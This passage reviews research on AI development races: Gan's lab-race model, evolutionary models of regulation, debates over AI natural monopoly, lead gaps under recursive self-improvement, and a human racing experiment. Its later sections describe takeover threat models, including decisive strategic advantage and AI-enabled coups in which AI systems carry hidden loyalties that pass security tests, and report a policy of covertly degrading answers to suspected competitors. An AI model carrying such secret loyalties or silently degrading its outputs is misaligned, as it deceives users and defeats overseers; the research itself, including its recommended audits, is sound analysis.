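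These results concern what firms know about each other's conduct. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what states know about each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, some rivals discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, they find public information less risky than private information. Armstrong and colleagues' figures mostly agree, although their teams were safest when they knew nothing at all. Those teams could not respond to one another, so they could use information only to judge how much caution they had to give up to win. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can also use information to punish a rival that breaks away.

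### How much faster labs race than they would together

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes the race in months and percentages, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's units of time don't correspond to calendar time. Gan uses the scenario from the first section, a takeoff that ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of the three labs chooses one share of its computing power for capability research and keeps it fixed, but Gan also calculates how the other two would respond if one committed to going slower.

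The danger comes from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the baseline level cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning.

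The table compares the labs' race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their total expected payoff. Each of the two middle rows leaves out one of the reasons to race.

| What the labs do | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Choose separately, but count all the danger their own research creates | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
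| Choose separately, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06 percent can still be a lot of computing power, because the scenario assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. After 69 months they would have almost 2,900 times as much as at the start, and 0.06 percent of that is more than three times what a racing lab uses for research in its first month. Under a milder common rule, which may delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

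The gap between racing and the common rule comes from two incentives. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds (the hazard externality), and each wants to beat the others to the prize. Gan measures the strength of these incentives by how much another month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) for a lab to accept it. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.0025, which just makes up for getting the profits later. A racing lab requires about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 makes up for the later profits, 0.005 comes from the externality and 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

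The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which of the two incentives Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap to the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Over both orders, the contest's share averages 65 percent. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning, three times the weight relative to that danger.

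### One lab's restraint, shared research and the White House accord

If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level set by the common rule, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. The restrained lab is safer, but the other two still compete for the prize, and either could ruin everyone. This result is less hopeful than that of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a convincing commitment slows the rivals too. In Gan's model, when one lab cuts back slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's ordinary business and speed up if it is worth less.

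Gan finds that if all labs published every capability finding immediately, they would race no faster than under a common rule. Because they would share one frontier, no lab could get ahead by moving faster, and any danger that a lab's research created would affect its own work as much as everyone else's. Releasing the weights of finished models falls well short of full publication. Delaying publication restores part of the head start, and keeping research private gives labs a reason to hurry again. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. It also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it does not count the harm that malicious users could do with published research.

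Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets no limit on speed. Each lab would gain as much as before from speeding up, so in the model the accord doesn't slow the race. It could still reduce the danger if audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent by taking computing power away from customers. Under a common rule, the same increase in safety research would bring the chance down to 4 percent. A fall of 21 percentage points would be a large benefit from a voluntary agreement, but the accord doesn't require labs to devote that much computing power to safety.

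Gan argues that a voluntary promise to go slower would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. This follows from having each lab choose one research share permanently, so the others cannot retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can retaliate, and in the middle range of hazards that is enough to keep them pacing. Gan acknowledges that letting strategies change over time could alter the speed of the race. The accord's audits might help with such strategies if rivals could see the results, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish them.

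### What Gan's numbers rest on

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this hard, but it isn't evidence that they would.

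No strength of contest produces the assumed 50 percent if a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months or if its chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent. Surveys that Gan cites put the median AI researcher's estimate of the danger at 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates, but the survey figures, if applied directly, fall outside the range where the calibration works. When the danger is that low, discounting and the externality alone push research above 50 percent, even without a contest.

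A lower estimate of the danger also changes the explanation for the race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when Gan removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the externality becomes slightly more important. Under either estimate of the danger, a common rule is much slower and safer than the race.

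The common rule also depends on safety knowledge growing with time. If it did not, a longer takeoff would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and even labs that acted together would have no reason to slow down. The rule serves only the labs' interests, leaving out the public's losses in a catastrophe, which would justify going slower, and customers' gains from better AI, which would justify going faster.

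### Leaders, laggards and safer technology

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that want to be first to use a powerful technology. Both gain knowledge over time, but not always at the same pace. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state that masters the technology completely can use it without risk. Stafford and colleagues had military rivals in mind, but a company tempted to release a model before it has finished testing faces a similar choice.

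The state that is behind can wait, or it can gamble by deploying an immature version of the technology. It waits if it minds losing only moderately or would have little chance of winning even if it gambled. In that case, the danger rises if it catches up, because both states start to deploy. If it is desperate not to lose and the immature version has some chance of working, it gambles. Catching up then reduces the danger, because with more knowledge it can deploy something equally powerful at less risk. A leader with a desperate rival may also deploy early to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

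This qualifies the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that a longer lead is safer. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, unlike Armstrong's, a rival that is behind may deploy its technology anyway, and the most dangerous case is a moderate gap between bitter enemies. Closing the gap would make such a race safer, and widening it until the laggard gives up might too. Stafford and colleagues advise against basing policy on this and would rather reduce the enmity, because enmity never makes the race safer in their model and often makes it more dangerous.

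Their other main finding is that safer technology can increase the overall danger. In one example with low enmity, the laggard does not deploy its most powerful version as long as each attempt has more than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to just under 17 percent, both sides deploy their most powerful version at every stage, and the race as a whole becomes more likely to end in disaster. Further improvements make the race safer. When enmity is high, safety research is less likely to backfire, because the rivals are already taking the largest risks.

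### When regulation helps and when it does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best strategy. Some developers always follow safety precautions, some never do, and others begin safely and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. Developers that ignore safety work s times as fast, but each has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

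If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it, and they collect it s times as fast, but each keeps it only with probability 1 − p. They do better together by being safe when 1 > s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/s.

What spreads through the population is a different matter, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Safe behaviour has the advantage only when

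p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers take precautions without regulation. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would be better off if all took precautions but drift towards skipping them, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, enforcing precautions does harm, since developers gain more from speed than they lose from the risk. With more than two developers in each race, regulation helps over a wider range.

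Copying an opponent's last move does little to keep a short race safe. A developer that starts safely against an unsafe one falls behind in the first round and never catches up, just as a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't close a lead its rival built in secret. In a long race, regular income matters more than the final prize, and safe behaviour mostly prevails by itself. Han and colleagues find that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking in long races when the danger is low.

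Few people would accept a 33 percent chance of disaster in exchange for faster AI. The limit is so high because developers in this model lose only their earnings in a disaster, and welfare means their average payoff. Han and colleagues show that the results for a short race don't change when its participants share the setback. But a catastrophe that also harmed everyone else would justify regulation at much lower probabilities. The researchers' warning against unnecessary rules is more plausible for ordinary product failures, where the company responsible bears most of the loss.

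### Which results survive a change of assumptions

A developer gains little from slowing down unless its rivals do too. Three models with almost nothing else in common share this result. It holds for the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the hazard is in the middle range, for the restrained lab in Gan's model, and for safe developers in a short race in Han and colleagues' model. But a leader facing a very high hazard can gain from slowing down even if its rival never does.

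Progress in safety is much less certain to make the race safer. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, labs speed up, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit, but the race still becomes less dangerous. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a small improvement can do more harm than good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, progress can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it changes. If the threshold, the level of capability the world can handle, rises faster, pacing becomes easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by keeping to it. But if safety work instead reduced the hazard above the threshold from a constant 1.1 to a constant 0.4, exceeding the threshold would deter firms less. With the numbers used earlier, firms that had been pacing without any risk would start to race and face a hazard of 0.4.

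The effect of fiercer rivalry also varies between models. In Stafford and colleagues' model, greater enmity between states never reduces the risk, and in Gan's, labs race harder when the contest is more decisive. In Fudenberg and Koh's, however, fiercer rivalry can make pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, raising β, the damage that a rival's progress does to a firm's profits, from 1 to 1.5 in the example lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes possible from 0.5 to 0.25. Firms that do each other more damage by racing have more to gain from an understanding to pace themselves, provided that each can see whether the other is keeping to it.

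The models also differ on whether more competitors increase the danger. In Gan's, going from two labs to four raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 81 percent if the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If each additional lab instead brings its own full hazard, labs may devote less to research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs. Polborn found the opposite because a developer with many rivals gains less from a small increase in risk. Gan's second version has the same effect, with the incentive to compete for the prize strongest at three labs, but the danger from the additional labs outweighs it.

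All these models take the value of a head start as given. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive reduces labs' capability research from 50 to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. The danger from racing therefore depends heavily on whether a lead of a few months fades or becomes permanent.

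## How a lead could turn into a lasting monopoly

Warnings about an AI monopoly can refer to three different outcomes. One company could dominate the market, as Google does in search, while its rivals' technology stays close to its own. A company could get so far ahead that no rival could catch up, however much it spent. Or a company, a government or a small group could become so powerful that no government could restrain it.

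| Outcome | What it requires | What could still undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A dominant firm | Lower costs than its rivals, or customers who find it hard to leave | A better or cheaper product, or an antitrust case |
| A firm no rival can catch | A lead in capability that lasts or grows, or control of something every rival needs | A government that breaks up the firm or makes it share its technology |
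| An actor no government can check | Enough force to defeat a state, or enough control over one from inside | Possibly nothing |

Technical leadership, market dominance and political control can occur separately. A firm whose customers rarely switch can dominate with a model that isn't the best, and a general with an army of obedient machines could seize a country without selling anything.

### High training costs and cheap followers

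*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes how the costs of AI favour large companies. Training a model is a large one-off expense, while answering each query is cheap, and the same model can edit text, check code or plan a holiday. The more customers a company has, the less each needs to contribute to the cost of training. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. In an invented example, training a model costs $10 billion and answering everybody's queries costs another $10 billion. One company would break even on revenue of $20 billion, but two companies with a model each would need $30 billion between them. If customers will pay only $25 billion in total, one of the two eventually has to leave the market.

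Price wars speed this up. Two companies with almost identical models push prices down towards the cost of answering a query, so neither recovers its training costs. Korinek and Vipra thought competition in late 2024 was close to this point, and compared it to the early years of digital platforms, when many companies lost money until only one or a few were left. Spending on computing power for the largest models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If training costs keep rising faster than revenue, the market will support fewer and fewer companies, but Korinek and Vipra leave open which will rise faster.

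Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small next to the size of the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion to answer users' queries and more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. But these figures count only one training run, and to stay at the frontier, a company has to pay for research and new models every few months. Goldstein and Salib accept that the leading companies lose money overall, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth.

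Their better argument is that fast followers can build on the leader's advance soon after and at lower cost. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that better techniques halve training costs every eight months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. If costs fell at that rate, matching it in December 2024 would have cost roughly $16 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a model better than GPT-4, though that figure left out the research behind it. Followers also benefit because performance rises slowly with computing power, so a model that is nearly as good can be far cheaper.

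A leader can therefore charge monopoly prices for a task only until cheaper models can do it. This is a strong argument against the fear that one firm will dominate the market, but a weaker one against the fear that rivals will never catch up. A model six months behind may do most office work well but be a poor substitute in AI research, where a slightly better model could speed up the development of the next one.

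### Users, chips and researchers

A popular product also produces data. If a company trains its models on its users' conversations, more users lead to a better model, which attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra think this loop is real but weaker than the pull of a social network, which people join because others have. They also cite research showing that a smaller company can catch up if the value of additional data falls quickly enough.

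Goldstein and Salib think user data now hardly matters. They argue that since late 2024, progress has come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This method depends more on well-designed problems than on customers' conversations. They don't rule out user data becoming important again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

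Customers' habits may protect a leading company more than its data does. People who pay a flat monthly fee for one assistant have little reason to pay for a second, and a business may have to adapt its software before it can switch. As remedies, Korinek and Vipra discuss common technical standards, which would let businesses change supplier easily, and services that offer several companies' models for a single fee.

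Revenue is a bigger advantage when it buys something that rivals then can't get. Chips are the obvious example, since Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for AI data centres' graphics processors, by one estimate from early 2024. Researchers prefer employers with enough chips for ambitious experiments, so a company that outbids its rivals for chips also attracts talent, and newcomers have to pay more to hire people away. Companies can also use money to keep other resources from rivals. In October 2024 OpenAI insisted that new investors agree not to fund its rivals. Earlier that year Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid it $650 million for a licence, a deal that drew attention from antitrust authorities as a possible takeover in disguise.

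Even so, a rich company can lose its lead. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had far more money and computing power than any start-up. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it, because investors were willing to fund them. A shortage of AI chips also attracts new suppliers, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all now design their own.

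A legal limit on each developer's computing power would stop a leader from using its revenue to extend its lead. But it would also stop a rich latecomer from outspending the leader, so it could protect a lead based on better methods. Export controls on chips slow foreign followers but let the leader buy as many chips as it can afford.

### The case for some market power

Even if a few companies earn monopoly profits for a while, Goldstein and Salib think this could be good. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. Aghion and Howitt argue that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they can't profit from them. Patents work on the same principle, by giving inventors a temporary monopoly. In AI, frontier companies can charge high prices for a new capability but have to innovate again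 when followers offer it cheaply a few months later.

Goldstein and Salib therefore oppose regulating AI like a water utility, with one approved supplier whose prices and quality the government controls. Experts disagree about how to improve AI, so many companies need to be free to make expensive bets, most of which will fail. Goldstein and Salib suggest that even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, the best response might be to do nothing for now.

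Goldstein and Salib's argument about prices, quality and innovation is persuasive as long as followers keep catching up. But the temporary profits that encourage companies to innovate also encourage them to rush. Goldstein and Salib say they are very sympathetic to concerns about catastrophic risk, but they treat those concerns as separate from market power. In models of the race, the two are connected because more market power makes the prize larger, and a larger prize gives developers more reason to rush.

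### A fixed delay and a growing gap

Cheaper training, more customers and more chips can each help a leader, but recursive self-improvement could let it use its better AI to build even better AI. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think the leader could keep widening its lead as long as further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly.

In Gan's scenario, a rival's delay stayed fixed while the gap in capability grew. A simple formula gives the size of such a gap. If capability doubles at regular intervals, and the follower is on the same path as the leader but a fixed time behind, it trails by a factor of

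2^(lag / doubling time).

The evaluator METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Its November estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months. At the November pace, a rival 3.6 months behind the leader can handle tasks half as long. If the doubling time fell to 1.2 months, the same rival would be three doublings behind, and the leader could handle tasks eight times as long.

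| Follower's lag | Gap if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Gap if it doubles every 1.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 3.6 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 7.2 months | 4 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 1,024 times |

The follower in this example can always do what the leader could do 3.6 months earlier, however fast both are improving. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars speeding up on a slip road three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. So a growing gap leads to a permanent monopoly only if the leader can use it to gain a lasting advantage before the follower reaches the same level, such as by sabotaging its rivals or taking control of the chip supply. The size of the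 gap is also hard to interpret, since having an AI that can handle tasks eight times as long doesn't make a company eight times as rich or powerful.

A lead measured in time can shrink as progress speeds up. Suppose the leader has 36 private ideas that the follower still has to find. If the follower finds 10 a month, it is 3.6 months behind. If public research and AI tools that anyone can buy raise that rate to 30 a month, the follower is only 1.2 months behind, and the leader would need 108 private ideas to stay 3.6 months ahead. Kokotajlo compares progress that everyone shares to a strong wind blowing on two cars. If the speedup comes from AI that each company builds and keeps for itself, the follower speeds up only once it has built comparable AI, and the lead in time stays the same.

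The delay itself grows only if the follower goes through the same stages more slowly than the leader did. Suppose the leader's takeoff lasts 18 months, as in Gan's scenario, and the follower starts 3.6 months late. If the follower has fewer chips and moves at 80 percent of the leader's speed at every stage, it needs 22.5 months and finishes 8.1 months behind. If it can copy enough of the leader's work to move 25 percent faster than the leader, it needs 14.4 months and the two finish together. Whether a lead lasts therefore depends on how much the leader can slow its followers and how much they can learn from it.

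### Keeping the best model away from rivals

A follower might use the leader's AI to do its own research. Suppose a company's sixth generation of models helps to build a seventh, which helps to build an eighth. A follower that can buy access to the eighth could use it to develop a ninth without having paid for the sixth or seventh. The follower would then benefit from recursive self-improvement too, and at a lower cost. It wouldn't necessarily get ahead, because the leader had the eighth generation first and would probably be using it for the same purpose. But the leader would have a strong reason to restrict access.

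The most thorough restriction is to keep the best model for internal use and sell only weaker or more specialised ones. This also leaves more chips for research, but the company loses revenue. Investors might cover the loss for a few years, but if AI was making the whole economy grow quickly, competitors that sold their best models would have much more money to reinvest. A company could avoid some of this loss by selling the results of its best model's work, such as software or drug designs, rather than access to the model. Lost revenue would be less of a problem for a government project, since taxes could fund it.

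A company can also sell its best model but forbid customers to use it to build competing ones. Such rules are mainly meant to prevent distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A ban is hard to enforce because customers collecting training data ask questions much like anyone else's. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning so that rivals can't learn from it, and has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs.

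In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a policy that let its product give worse answers, without telling the user, to anyone who appeared to be training a competing system. Andy Konwinski criticises the policy in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), objecting most to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make this decision. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Customers' complaints would carry less weight if no other company had a comparable model, because customers could not take their business elsewhere.

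Competitors can't distill a model that its owner never releases, but they can steal it. Stolen model weights would give a follower the leader's current capability at once, provided it had enough chips to run the model. Staff who leave can also take what they know to a competitor or start one, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. Both routes may become less useful as development speeds up, though. Spies would have months to do what once took industrial spies decades, and if AI systems carried out most of the research, fewer people would know secrets worth taking to a competitor.

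Open weights also weaken a monopoly, because once a capable model is free to download, a leader can charge only for what its own model does better. Companies that trail have a commercial reason to release weights. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta entered late with a model below the frontier, so giving it away was its only way to be relevant, and this cost Meta little because it earns its money from advertising. But the reason to release weights may disappear once a company catches up. Konwinski would like governments and philanthropists to fund an open research commons with frontier-scale computing power, though he concedes that its budget could not match those of the largest labs.

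Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could force leading developers to publish research results and give outsiders prompt access to their most intelligent tools. This would counter the feedback loop directly. Like releasing open weights, it could also give dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them, a risk Korinek and Vipra acknowledge.

### Influence over the rules

Kokotajlo lists lobbying for regulations that keep out competitors among the ways a company could lengthen its lead. Even sensible safety rules can have this effect. If every developer of powerful models must spend $100 million a year on tests, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 1 percent of it on them, while one with $500 million spends 20 percent. Rules that apply only above a certain level of capability spare most small companies, but not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. More broadly, Konwinski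 worries that fear of misuse could lead society to let a few private companies decide who may work on the most advanced AI.

Governments can also use regulation to restrain a leader. In July 2024 the American, British and European competition authorities raised concerns in a joint statement about control over chips, data and other inputs, and about partnerships between AI companies. Korinek and Vipra want regulators to have stronger powers to block acquisitions in advance, because undoing a merger doesn't reverse the transfer of trade secrets. They also consider rules like those for public utilities, which would stop a company from favouring some customers over others. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. If AI became essential to most businesses, the power to choose who gets it first would be very valuable.

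A government can stop a dominant firm if it acts in time. Antitrust cases often take years, so an 18-month takeoff could be over before a court ruled. A government that expected such a takeoff could move faster by other means, such as seizing data centres, but it would then control the AI itself.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The strongest form of the table's last outcome, an actor no government can check, is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. Its holder might be too cautious or too ethical to use it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* explains that Bostrom's main argument that an AI could gain such an advantage is about speed. If an AI went from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it in days or even hours, a project with a lead of a few weeks would complete that jump before anyone could respond.

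The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, according to *Superintelligence 6*, and the writer Kevin Kelly expects slower processes to hold up faster thinking. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online discussion of Bostrom's book led by Katja Grace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion that became 10,000 times as productive would still account for only a modest share of world output. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. AI budgets have grown since then, and a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase in productivity to match Christiano's larger case.

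Another participant replied that nobody needs half the world economy to dominate it, because control of the main armies might be enough. Christiano thought it more likely that states would confiscate a dominant company's assets. He took more seriously the possibility that the resources that matter might suddenly change. If AI research abruptly became decisive, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. For that to happen, almost everyone else would have to underestimate AI research until it was too late. That was easier to imagine in 2014 than it is now, when investors and governments compete for chips and researchers.

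In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019), Kokotajlo argued that even a slower takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage. A common objection is that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that during and after the industrial revolution, a technological lead of 30 years was plausibly enough to dominate the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3.6 months and three years might be enough.

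He later decided that he had made keeping such a lead sound too easy, because a lead measured in time tends to shrink when everyone speeds up. He still thought that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He imagined such a company using advanced AI to take over the United States government from within, through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, rather than fighting a war against the country.

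### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and a coup can fail because too many of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways it could happen:

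- **Open loyalty:** a head of state or military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey that leader alone.
- **Secret loyalty:** the head of an AI project builds systems that serve everyone normally and pass security tests, but that will side with their maker in a coup. Armies and ministries then install them.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people in a company or government have sole use of AI that surpasses humans at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. They use it to gain power until they can take over.

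A coup requires a much smaller advantage than world domination does, because its leaders only have to overcome the institutions of their own country. They may not even need a lead over other AI developers, because a president could replace every soldier with loyal machines that run on models many companies sell. But a coup would not end competition from other countries unless the country where it happened already led in AI.

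The level of market competition is also a poor measure of this danger. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies that each take in $10 trillion a year, with competition holding their profit margins to about 1 percent. None has market power in the economic sense, but all four are immensely powerful. If the army and the civil service ran on one company's models, its chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in them even if the company's profit margins were thin.

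Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against using AI for a coup and share their most advanced capabilities with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single developer could compromise all of those systems at once. If the head of one company plotted a coup, rival companies with comparable models could use their AI to help detect and resist it. Rivals would be much less help against a head of state who could take control of all the companies.

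## Experiments with people, role-play games and AI agents

Race models need assumptions about how developers respond to danger and to each other. In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who had also worked on the evolutionary model of regulation, published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tested how people respond when they race for money. A follow-up a month later had AI agents play the same game. The role-play game Intelligence Rising is much less controlled, but its players can negotiate, threaten and form alliances.

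### The rules of the experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and the main analysis used data from 338 of them. Each played a company in a technological race against one other person. In every round, both players chose a Safe or an Unsafe move at the same time. A Safe move advanced a company 1 step, and an Unsafe move advanced it 1.5 steps. Each move also earned points. The table gives A's points and then B's.

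| | B: Safe | B: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A: Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

An Unsafe move earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one, whatever the other player did. This was small compared with the 100-point prize for whoever was further ahead at the end, which the players split if they tied. Every race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Races would therefore last nine rounds on average, but players could not know when to make a final push.

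The danger came at the end. The winner could suffer a setback and lose every point from the race, with a probability of

maximum risk × share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. After a tie, each player faced a separate risk based on their own moves. A loser faced no risk, however many Unsafe moves they had made. Throughout the race, players could see both sides' progress, points and accumulated risk.

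### A race worked by hand

Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and the race ends after five rounds.

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's points | B's points | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5 |
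| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 |

A wins by half a step and has 108.4 points, including the prize. Three of A's five moves were Unsafe, so the chance of a setback is 60 percent × 3/5, or 36 percent. A's expected score is therefore about 69 points. B keeps 6.6 points for certain.

If B had played Unsafe in round 4, the players would have tied with 58 points each and a 36 percent chance of losing them. On average, this tie would have been worth about 37 points to B, more than five times as much as losing safely. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, it would have been worth about 27 points.

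The next table shows what a player can expect from a race of average length if both players make the same move in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With players this rigid, there is no dilemma at a maximum risk of 10 percent, because two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is a stag hunt, so each player does best by matching the other. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only at a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 percent, which the experiment did not include.

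Real players could vary their moves, which makes restraint harder. Against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step. In a nine-round race, that move carries a risk of only 10 percent, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. A careful player therefore has to be ready to answer an Unsafe move with another.

### Both preregistered hypotheses failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. But from the second round onwards, people in both groups played Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. The researchers also measured each person's general attitude to risk beforehand by having them pick one of six gambles. They expected this attitude to predict how people raced, but it did not.

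Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent later. Many people had opened with an Unsafe move and then responded to their opponent, so the researchers revised their model, and the new version predicted a clearer difference at low risk. This group did play Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time, and its difference from each of the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, the groups played at different times and their makeup differed. South Africans made up 69 percent of this group but only 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. In the main analysis, which adjusts for nationality, age and sex, the maximum risk has no significant effect.

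The danger had strikingly little effect on players' choices. At a 90 percent risk, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect fewer than 7. With standard settings, the revised model, in which successful strategies spread, predicts Unsafe play of about 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three levels of risk. It comes closer to the actual results only when players copy success much less reliably and switch strategies at random more often.

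### What went with Unsafe play

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns in the 2,888 decisions people made after the first round. These findings are exploratory, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as confirmed results. In the table, a positive coefficient means Unsafe play was more likely. The right-hand column comes from the kind of model the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair of players its own baseline rate of Unsafe play.

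| Circumstance | Main analysis | Preregistered kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last move was Unsafe | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Player is one step further ahead | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
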